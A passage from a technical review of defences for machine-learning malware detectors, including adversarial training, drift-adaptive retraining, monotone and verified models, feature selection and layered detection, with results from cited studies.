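ReversingLabs applied random changes of both kinds during training. It altered lists of features instead of files, so it could produce several versions of every training sample, including the benign ones, while the model was learning. A benign file with unusual header features keeps its benign label, so the model learns that such features alone don't prove malice.

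The company then made up to ten random changes to each of millions of test files. It reports that the retrained model changed its verdict on almost none of them, in either direction, and performed as well as before on unmodified files. It says it will train all its later models for Windows programs this way.

These results are weak evidence of resistance to guided attacks, because ReversingLabs trained with random augmentation and tested on the same kind of random changes, with no attacker searching for the most damaging one. Random changes to whole programs gave Lucas and colleagues' MalConv detector very little protection against guided attacks. ReversingLabs chose which features to change by hand, which may have helped, but it doesn't report a guided attack. It also says overall performance did not drop without giving the TPR or FPR, so the FPR could have risen by a few tenths of a point.

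### Retraining as malware changes

Vendors must retrain detectors to keep up with both drift and deliberate evasion. A vendor that retrains every month must therefore decide whether to alter this month's malware, older malware or both for adversarial training.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested these options on AdvDA, a detector that converts each program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. The network trains on many older files and a few recent ones, with a penalty for representing the two groups differently. The penalty helps the network apply what it learned from old malware to new malware.

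The older malware dated from March to May 2024. From July, the researchers updated the model each month with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's malware, which gave five test periods. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

The two attacks were PGD and MalGuise. PGD changes every pixel of the image slightly and doesn't produce a working program. MalGuise changes the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code, and uses the detector's score to choose which calls to reroute. Without a defence, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time.

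The five defences continued AdvDA's training on altered files. Three used PGD to alter the recent files. Of these three, one left the older files unaltered, one altered them to raise the model's error, and one altered them to move the model's predictions as far as possible from those on the original files. The other two defences used MalGuise, one on recent malware alone and the other on both recent and older malware.

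Li and colleagues set thresholds by false positive rate. When PGD training left the older files unaltered, PGD attacks with a small budget succeeded 40% of the time at a 0.5% false positive rate, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. A threshold that allows more false positives makes evasion harder because the attacker has to lower the score further. Altering the older files as well cut the average success rate to between 2% and 5%.

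That protection depended on the size of the change. When an attack could make changes up to four times as large, a detector trained on small changes to both sets of files let through 70% of altered malware at the 2% setting, while one trained on the larger changes let through 9%.

The results for MalGuise matter more to a vendor because it produces actual programs. The figures below are averages over the three FPR settings and five test periods. The PGD row shows the small-budget version that altered older files to raise the model's error.

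| Files altered in training | MalGuise success | Clean TPR | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Recent malware, with MalGuise | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Recent and older malware, with MalGuise | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |
| Recent and older files, with PGD | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |

Altering only the recent malware removed more than half of the successful attacks, with almost no loss of clean TPR and about half an hour of extra work a month. Altering the older malware as well lowered the attack success rate by less than two more points, took 24 times as long, and reduced the clean TPR by 32 to 44 points, depending on the FPR setting.

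Older malware may still be useful for making modified samples despite this result. In the version that performed worse, the altered files replaced the original older malware, so the model lost most of its examples of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues did not test keeping the originals and adding the altered versions.

Training against one attack did not protect detectors against the other. PGD still succeeded every time against the detectors trained with MalGuise. At the 1% and 2% settings, nearly all the PGD-trained detectors resisted MalGuise no better than the undefended one, and some did worse. A vendor that chose PGD for convenience would probably have gained no protection against MalGuise, the attack that produces real files.

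The MalGuise figures are uncertain. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions had caught. At the strictest setting, a 0.5% FPR, this left between 54 and 257 files a month, probably the easiest to detect. That setting still allows five times as many false alarms as a 0.1% FPR. The benign files had no dates, so the study can't show whether newer benign software would have raised the FPR.

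### A new campaign with few known files

Early in a malware campaign, a vendor may have only a handful of files to learn from. *Phantomware* proposes making training samples from benign files instead. The method uses the 128 numbers that a MalConv network computes for each file just before classifying it.

The method first takes the average of these numbers for the few known malicious files and subtracts the average for selected benign files. It gives more weight to the numbers that separate the two groups clearly. The result is a direction, Δ, that leads from benign software towards the new family. Each synthetic sample is then

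m = g + αΔ,

where g is the list of numbers for a benign file and α is a random value between 0.1 and 1. The benign files are either those closest to the new malware or those at the edges of the benign collection. No program corresponds to m, so there is nothing to run or check, and one known malicious file is enough to start.

The experiment imitated new campaigns using 57 malware families, one at a time. For each family, MalConv was trained on five files from that family and on the rest of the malware, then tested on the family's ten most recent files. Before retraining, MalConv caught 510 of the 570 test files, or 89%. It missed at least one file in 23 families. For those families, retraining only the final layer with 50 synthetic samples raised the overall total to 558, or 98%.

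Increasing the number of synthetic samples from 50 to 500 brought no further improvement. Adversarial examples made from the same five files worked about as well for most families, but generating them with 11 attacks took nearly 11 hours per family, while the synthetic samples took about six minutes.

But the false positive rate rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Adversarial examples had a similar effect, with a rate above 10% for three families. This happens because a small α in the formula puts a sample labelled malicious very close to a benign file.

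At an FPR of 1% to 8%, a vendor that scans a million benign files a day would get 10,000 to 80,000 false alarms daily. The threshold was also not reset after retraining, so some of the extra detections may have come simply from flagging more files. Lowering the original detector's threshold until its FPR matched the retrained detector's would show how much the synthetic samples added.

A retrained detector with so many false positives can't replace the main one. It could still be useful for a few days as a filter that sends suspicious files for slower analysis and blocks nothing itself.

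### Files that the old version caught

A new version of a detector can have a higher TPR than the old one and still miss malware that the old one caught. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this security regression. A file that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies is a negative flip.

The invented example below compares two versions on the same 10,000 malicious files.

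| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 9,300 | 300 |
| Old version missed | 350 | 50 |

The TPR rises from 96.0% to 96.5%, but 300 files that customers were protected against now get through. Signatures can cover those exact files, but not slightly altered versions of them.

*Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measured the effect with four Android detectors, three data sets and five ways of updating a model on new data. Up to 3–6% of the malware that a detector had caught became undetected after an update. Adversarial retraining can cause losses of similar size. When MalConv's clean TPR fell from 96.1% to 89.8% after 10,000 batches of displacement training, at least 6.3% of the malicious test files must have become undetected, and more if the new model also caught files the old one had missed.

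One remedy is to discourage flips during training. The Android researchers added a penalty for regressions to the usual training loss. Mandiant's patent *Churn-aware machine learning for cybersecurity threat detection* describes scoring the new training data with the old model and using those scores to adjust how much weight some of the files get when training the new one. The patent doesn't establish that Mandiant's products use this method.

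Keeping a new model close to the old one may preserve the old model's mistakes. A vendor would want to preserve only the correct verdicts, and identifying those again requires accurate labels.

Another remedy is to keep the old detector unchanged and add a second one behind it. *Phantomware* describes EXE-scanner, which is trained only on adversarial examples and checks files that the first detector has passed. Adding it raised the detection rate from 91% to more than 97%, although the test used the same attacks as the training. If the product flags a file when either detector does, the second detector can't remove existing detections, but it can add false alarms. Two detectors that each have an FPR of 0.1% together flag up to 0.2% of benign files, so both may need stricter thresholds. A stricter threshold for the first detector would bring back some regressions.

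Before a release, the vendor should run the old and new versions of the detector on the same files and examine those whose verdict changed. The overall TPR can't show whether the 300 malicious files that the new version no longer detects are ten-year-old samples of little importance or part of a campaign that is still active.

### Allowlists and staged release

An allowlist exempts files that the vendor knows to be benign. The simplest kind stores a hash of each approved file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. An attacker can't easily make malware that matches the hash, but an updated version of the benign program won't match it either. Trend Micro's combination of similarity hashes and digital signatures, described earlier, is one way to cover new versions of system files.

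Allowlists can also hide a worsening model. Suppose retraining raises the scores of a company's accounting program, and the vendor exempts the current version. The complaints stop, but the score is still high, so the detector will flag the next version. The vendor should keep exempted files in its test set and score them with the allowlist switched off.

In a staged release, the vendor sends the new model to a small group of machines and watches for problems before sending it to the rest. This catches false positives on common files more reliably than on rare ones. A false positive on a core Windows file should appear on the first machines that scan it. If a program is on one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 10,000 randomly chosen machines has a 63% chance of including it, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. False positives on rare programs will often go unnoticed until the full release,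 though they also harm fewer people.

The vendor can reduce the risk further by letting the new model score files without acting on them while the old one still makes the decisions. If the new model can quarantine files, the vendor should treat machines that stop reporting as a warning, because a faulty update can disable computers and cut them off from the network, as McAfee's did in 2010.

### Correcting a reported false positive

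When a customer reports a false positive, the vendor first has to confirm that the file is benign. It can then exempt the file and add it to the data for the next model. But the exemption doesn't cover other files, and some software produces new ones all the time. Office documents with macros, which are small programs stored inside the document, are a common example of such files.

*Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) tests a way to correct a deployed model immediately, without fully retraining it. The experiment used 58 benign files, generated by popular business software, that were hard for detectors to classify. A boosted-tree model had looked like the best choice, partly because of its results on general test data and partly because its features were easier to explain, but it failed on these files.

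The method, passive-aggressive learning, leaves the model unchanged when it classifies a file correctly. When the model makes an error, the method makes the smallest change that fully corrects it. Suppose a model adds up the weights of a file's features, flags any total above 0, and aims to keep benign files at −1 or below. A benign document with three features scores 0.5. To reach −1, the score has to fall by 1.5, so the method subtracts 0.5 from each of the three weights. Ordinary training with a step size of 0.1 would subtract only 0.1 from each, leaving the score at 0.2 and the document still flagged.

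A model that learned by ordinary small steps wrongly flagged 22 of the 58 files (37.9%) when nobody corrected it. Updating it after each error lowered the average to about 15 files (26.5%). MalConv with passive-aggressive updates corrected its false positives after fewer errors. It was not the most accurate model on the general data, but the researchers preferred it because customers could quickly adapt it to their own files.

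Such a correction can let malware through. In the example, a malicious document with the same three features also loses 1.5 points, so the TPR may fall until the vendor lowers the threshold. If someone reports malware as a false positive and nobody checks, the update trains the detector to pass it. Correcting only the affected customer's copy limits the damage from both problems, but customers may then end up with slightly different detectors, none of which exactly matches the model the vendor tested.

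## Other defences when more modified samples stop helping

When the tests described earlier show that another round of retraining isn't worth running, a defender can change how the model uses its features, train it against every modification in a defined set, clean its input, choose different features or add other kinds of detector.

### Monotone classifiers

Adding features to a file can never lower a monotone classifier's score. Such a classifier therefore resists added content of any kind and in any amount, provided that the additions never lower a feature's value. Retraining protects mainly against the kinds of added content found in the modified samples it uses.

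To make a linear model monotone, the defender only has to forbid negative weights. Suppose an ordinary detector gives a program 2 points for encrypting files and 1 for deleting backups, and subtracts 2 if it has a help file. The monotone version ignores the help file. Both flag any score above 1.5.

| Program | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that encrypts files and deletes backups | 3 | 3 |
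| The same malware with a help file added | 1 | 3 |
| Malware that only encrypts files | 2 | 2 |
| The same malware with a help file added | 0 | 2 |
| Benign encryption tool with a help file | 0 | 2 |

Adding a help file hides both malicious programs from the ordinary detector, but the monotone detector still catches them. However, the monotone detector also flags the benign tool. Raising its threshold to 2.5 would clear the tool, but the detector would then miss the malware that only encrypts files, with or without the help file. A vendor that holds the FPR fixed would therefore miss some malware in exchange for the protection.

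Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built a monotone MalConv by resetting negative weights to zero after each training step. When they appended bytes to 1,000 malicious files, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time against the ordinary MalConv and 0.6% of the time against the monotone one. On unmodified files, the monotone model had a lower true positive rate than the ordinary one (88.8% versus 97.2%) but almost the same precision (90.8% versus 91.3%).

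Some attacks succeeded, although in theory none should have. MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a padding value, which the model had learned to score as slightly suspicious. Appended bytes replaced some of that padding, so they removed slightly suspicious content from the input.

The stable precision also doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. In the test by Oliveira and colleagues described earlier, a non-negative MalConv wrongly flagged 87.72% of the programs in a fresh Windows installation.

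A larger Windows experiment shows how much the features matter. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used 1.1 million programs and kept only features that attackers can't easily change to lower the score. So they dropped the network addresses a program contacts. They also replaced the separate features for each packing tool with a single feature for any packing, because an attacker can switch tools.

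On average over five test dates, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The ordinary classifier had more features, so the monotonicity constraint may not explain the whole difference.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either classifier did, and they tightened both thresholds to offset the extra false alarms. Together the classifiers caught 73% of malware at an FPR of about 1.1%. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and none of the changes the researchers listed as easy to make could hide those files from it.

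If the ordinary classifier misses all altered malware, the monotone classifier alone catches more malware overall than the ordinary one only when at least 17% of malware is altered. The combined detector catches more once about 2% is altered, not counting its slightly higher false positive rate.

Microsoft also runs the two kinds together. It put its first monotone models into Defender's cloud service in late 2018, citing this research, and later had three in use. They detect less malware overall than the ordinary models, but Microsoft says one of them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The company gives no false positive rate for them, so this benefit can't be weighed against false alarms.

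The two designs treat digital signatures differently. Incer and colleagues let a trusted company's signature lower the score, because they assume attackers can't obtain one. Microsoft has its monotone models ignore certificates, because some attackers have impersonated registered businesses to get them. It cites LockerGoga, ransomware with a valid signature, as an example. If the designer is wrong about which way attackers can move a feature, the guarantee fails for that feature.

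### A newer design that loses less

Most neural networks add up the contributions of all features, so benign ones can cancel malicious ones. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) replaced the sum with a maximum in their Android detector, MalSets. The network computes 200 numbers for each feature in an app, then keeps the highest value of each number across all the features. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but not lower them. A final layer without negative weights turns the 200 maxima into a score.

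One study trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps and tested them over 30 months. Five attacks, one using full knowledge of the model, could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app, but none evaded a monotone detector.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
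| Deep network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

MalSets still lost a fifth of its F1, but its monotone version did about as well as the ordinary boosted trees. One reason is that MalSets uses every feature, including ones that first appeared after training, while the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. Under any monotone model, a benign app that contains all the features of a malicious one must score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with all features.

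The experiment also compares monotonicity with retraining. The researchers altered every malicious app and let them into the monthly updates. This cut the strongest attack's success rate against the ordinary version of MalSets from 96.5% to 24.5%. The ordinary version's F1 was then 36.7%, and the monotone version's was hardly better at 38.4%, given the variation between runs. But when attackers kept altering each app until the detector was too confident to send it for labelling, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3%, while the monotone version's did not change. Without attacks, the ordinary version was almost ten points ahead.

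The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove malicious features. It also doesn't stop attackers from corrupting the training data, for instance by adding benign apps that contain malicious-looking features.

### Verified training

Adversarial training searches for modified malware that evades the classifier, but a failed search doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. Verified training calculates a lower bound on the score malware could receive after any permitted change, and trains the model to keep that bound above the detection threshold.

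In the earlier three-feature example, an attacker starts with the features [1,0,0] and may add the other two. Before the training step, the detector's total *z* could be anywhere between −0.5 and 2, so some versions might escape. After the step, *z* lies between 1.98 and 3.24, which is above zero for every version, so there is no need to test them one by one. In a network with several layers, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so a file may fail the check even if no permitted change would let it escape detection. A file that passes is still guaranteed to be detected after any permitted change.

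Chen and colleagues applied this to PDF malware. They divided each document's tree into the 42 branches directly under its root and trained a network to withstand any insertion into one branch and any deletion from one branch. The branch that holds the pages has 1,195 yes/no features, so it alone allows 2^1,195 combinations.

Their measure, verified robust accuracy, is the share of malicious test PDFs that the calculation proves the model will still flag after any permitted change. The table gives this share for four sets of changes.

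| Model | FPR | Insert in one branch | Delete from one branch | Delete from two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarially retrained | 0.15% | 0% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Verified for one-branch changes | 0.56% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified for insertions anywhere too | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
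| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% |

The third row is the paper's main result. Its first three shares average 92.27%, and the model's accuracy on unmodified files was 99.74%. That accuracy figure obscures most of the increase in false positives. The FPR is far below the 53% or more that earlier retraining produced in another PDF detector, but it is eight times that of the ordinary network. A vendor that scans a million benign files a day would get 5,600 false alarms instead of 700.

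All five adversarially retrained networks kept an FPR between 0.07% and 0.15%. None had any verified protection against insertions, though they may still resist some. The network in the second row resisted 84.6% of the single-insertion attacks described earlier, so its true robustness to such insertions is between 0% and 84.6%. Against deletions, retraining did nearly as well as verified training, and slightly better when the attacker could delete from two branches. The false positives from verified training were therefore justified mainly by its protection against insertions.

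An attacker can also make changes outside the verified set. Chen and colleagues ran a genetic attack that could insert, delete and replace objects anywhere in a PDF, and checked that each altered file was still malicious. The attack eventually evaded the main verified model with every starting file. It needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network, so the training made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

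An attack designed for the monotone trees defeated them much sooner, with at most ten feature changes. It moved the malicious code to another part of the document, which counts as both a deletion and an insertion. When the researchers instead put malicious content into a benign PDF, the main verified model missed all 250 files. The model verified for insertions anywhere caught 50.8% of them, and the monotone trees caught 48.8%.

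The main verified model took 84 minutes to train, compared with seven for the equivalent retrained network. Scanning should take no longer, because the networks have the same structure. Model size is a bigger obstacle than training time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues consider guarantees of robustness in real use intractable for all but the most trivial models. The PDF collection was also an easy test. Monotone trees caught about 99% of its malware, whereas the monotone classifier of Incer and colleagues caught 61.9% of Windows malware.

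### Removing or masking bytes

Training on appended bytes lowered MalConv's clean TPR more than training on changes to code did. A defender can avoid that training by removing the appended bytes before classification. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which setting all non-executable bytes to zero made attacks on those bytes much less successful and kept accuracy high. An attacker can respond by disguising which bytes are executable.

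Changes to the code are harder to undo. A defender can counter rewriting by converting every program to one standard form before classifying it, so that different versions of the same code look alike. This requires knowing all the transformations that attackers use. Every file, including benign ones, must also be disassembled and transformed many times, which may take too long for routine scanning. Even then, displaced code is hard to standardize, because an attacker can fill the gaps it leaves with instructions whose effect can't be determined without running the program.

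The remaining option is to mask random parts of the code in the hope of covering the attacker's changes. Lucas and colleagues masked 25% of the executable bytes in each file. This lowered the success rate of displacement attacks from 86% to 65%, but it also lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 96% to 56%. By the break-even formula given earlier, masking would increase overall detection only if more than about two thirds of all malware used the attack. Adversarial training on displaced code did far better, with an attack success rate of 14% and a clean TPR of 95%.

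Random masking probably lowers accuracy so much because it destroys evidence in every file, altered or not. If each byte has a 25% chance of being masked, an eight-byte sequence that identifies malware has about a 10% chance of escaping masking entirely.

### Choosing features that are harder to manipulate

Using different features can help when the current ones don't separate altered malware from benign software, a problem retraining can't fix. The direction in which an attacker can change each feature matters, as does feature density, discussed earlier.

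*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) shows how a poor choice of features undermines even a monotone model. Many Windows detectors record the share of a file that each byte value makes up. If zeros make up 10% of a file and an attacker doubles its size by adding other bytes, the share of zeros falls to 5%. A monotone model's score can then fall too, even though the attacker has only added content.

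The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The last column gives the share of these files still detected after all eight attacks. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

| Detector | AUC | Still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, standard features | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees, standard features | 92.7% | 73.5% |
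| Random forest, 40 features chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest, only features that no known attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |

Removing the features that attacks had lowered stopped every attack and reduced the random forest's AUC by one point. The defender needs only a set of adversarial examples, 1,033 in this case, to choose which features to remove. But a random forest isn't monotone, so this result doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail, and with only 200 files tested, the true evasion rate could still be nearly 2%. If an attack lowered one of the remaining features, the defender would have to select features again.

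ERDALT, the researchers' own method, combines features instead of discarding them all. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count for the first falls by one and the count for the second rises by one, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from adversarial examples and feeds them to a monotone network. It did no better here than adversarial training on a random forest, which had a higher AUC.

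AUC summarises performance across every threshold, so a one-point difference is weak evidence of how the TPR at 0.1% FPR would change. A vendor would have to measure that TPR before removing features from a working detector.

### Adding signatures and behavioural analysis

A second detector that uses other evidence may catch what the static model misses. For example, appended bytes never run, so they shouldn't change a program's behaviour. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (September 2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues tested how much this helps with a three-layer detector. The first layer has 236 public signatures and a list of known benign files. The second is a boosted-tree model that uses static features. The third is a neural network that uses a report of the program's behaviour in an emulator, which imitates Windows without running the file on a real machine.

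The standard version emulates every file that the first two layers don't identify as malicious or known to be benign. Emulation takes about eight seconds a file, and most benign files go through it, so the average scan took at least four seconds. Faster versions used two cut-offs on the static score and emulated only the files that scored between them. They scanned about ten times as fast, and one of them still caught about 96% of unmodified malware, but at an FPR of about 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% standard.

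Ponte and colleagues then altered 700 malicious files by adding benign content or appending bytes. The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. Attackers may well know them, since antivirus products often store signatures on the user's machine. Part of the 75% was luck, because some of the benign content the attack inserted happened to match a signature.

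The behavioural layer added little protection. In the standard version, where it was trained on all the available reports, it stopped a few of the files that had passed the first two layers. In the fastest version to train, where it was trained on only 3,373 reports, it stopped almost none. The attacks hadn't changed the programs' behaviour, so the behavioural model was probably too weak to recognise the malware even before it was modified. In the faster versions, an attacker could also avoid the behavioural layer entirely by pushing the static score below the lower cut-off.

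These results probably overstate the system's robustness, because the researchers designed their attacks against only the first two layers or substitutes for them, and nobody attacked the behavioural model directly. Behavioural analysis may still be useful, since the commercial behavioural model that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened resisted nearly all their attacks while keeping its 99% accuracy on unmodified samples.

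### Comparing the options

The defences below were tested on different data sets and with different measures, so the results show each defence's drawbacks in its own test but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Attacks that remain | Cost in clean performance | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone model | Any addition that doesn't lower a feature | Removing or replacing malicious features | TPR 74.6% → 61.9% at about 1% FPR | Usually none |
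| Verified training | All changes in a chosen set, for files that pass the check | Changes outside the set | FPR 0.07% → 0.56% | Longer training only |
| Zeroing non-executable bytes | Appended and other unused bytes | Changes to code, disguised bytes | Small | Parsing each file |
| Random masking | Some changes to code | Most displacement attacks | TPR 96% → 56% | Little |
| Removing fragile features | Known ways of lowering the score | New ways of lowering it | AUC 96.2% → 95.2% | None, but needs review as attacks change |
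| Signatures and behavioural analysis | Known malware, changes that leave behaviour alone | Attackers who know the signatures and static model | Depends on the thresholds | At least 4 seconds a file in the standard version |

Adversarial training on added content is pointless for a fully monotone model, because no addition can lower the malware score. It makes more sense to run a monotone model beside an ordinary one and train the ordinary one on malware with rewritten or removed parts. Incer and colleagues showed that such a pair can keep nearly all of its clean TPR, although they didn't adversarially train the ordinary model.

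Zeroing non-executable bytes should also combine well with training on displaced and rewritten code. Zeroing would erase appended bytes, and training would help the classifier recognise malware despite the code changes that zeroing can't undo. None of the studies above tested this combination.

Verified training can replace adversarial training for the changes it covers, though it causes more false alarms. Adversarial training handles changes too complicated to verify. In a layered detector, the defender can harden the static and behavioural models separately. Two defences are not necessarily better than one. Adding adversarial training to ERDALT stopped the last 4% of attacks but lowered its AUC by 7.5 points.
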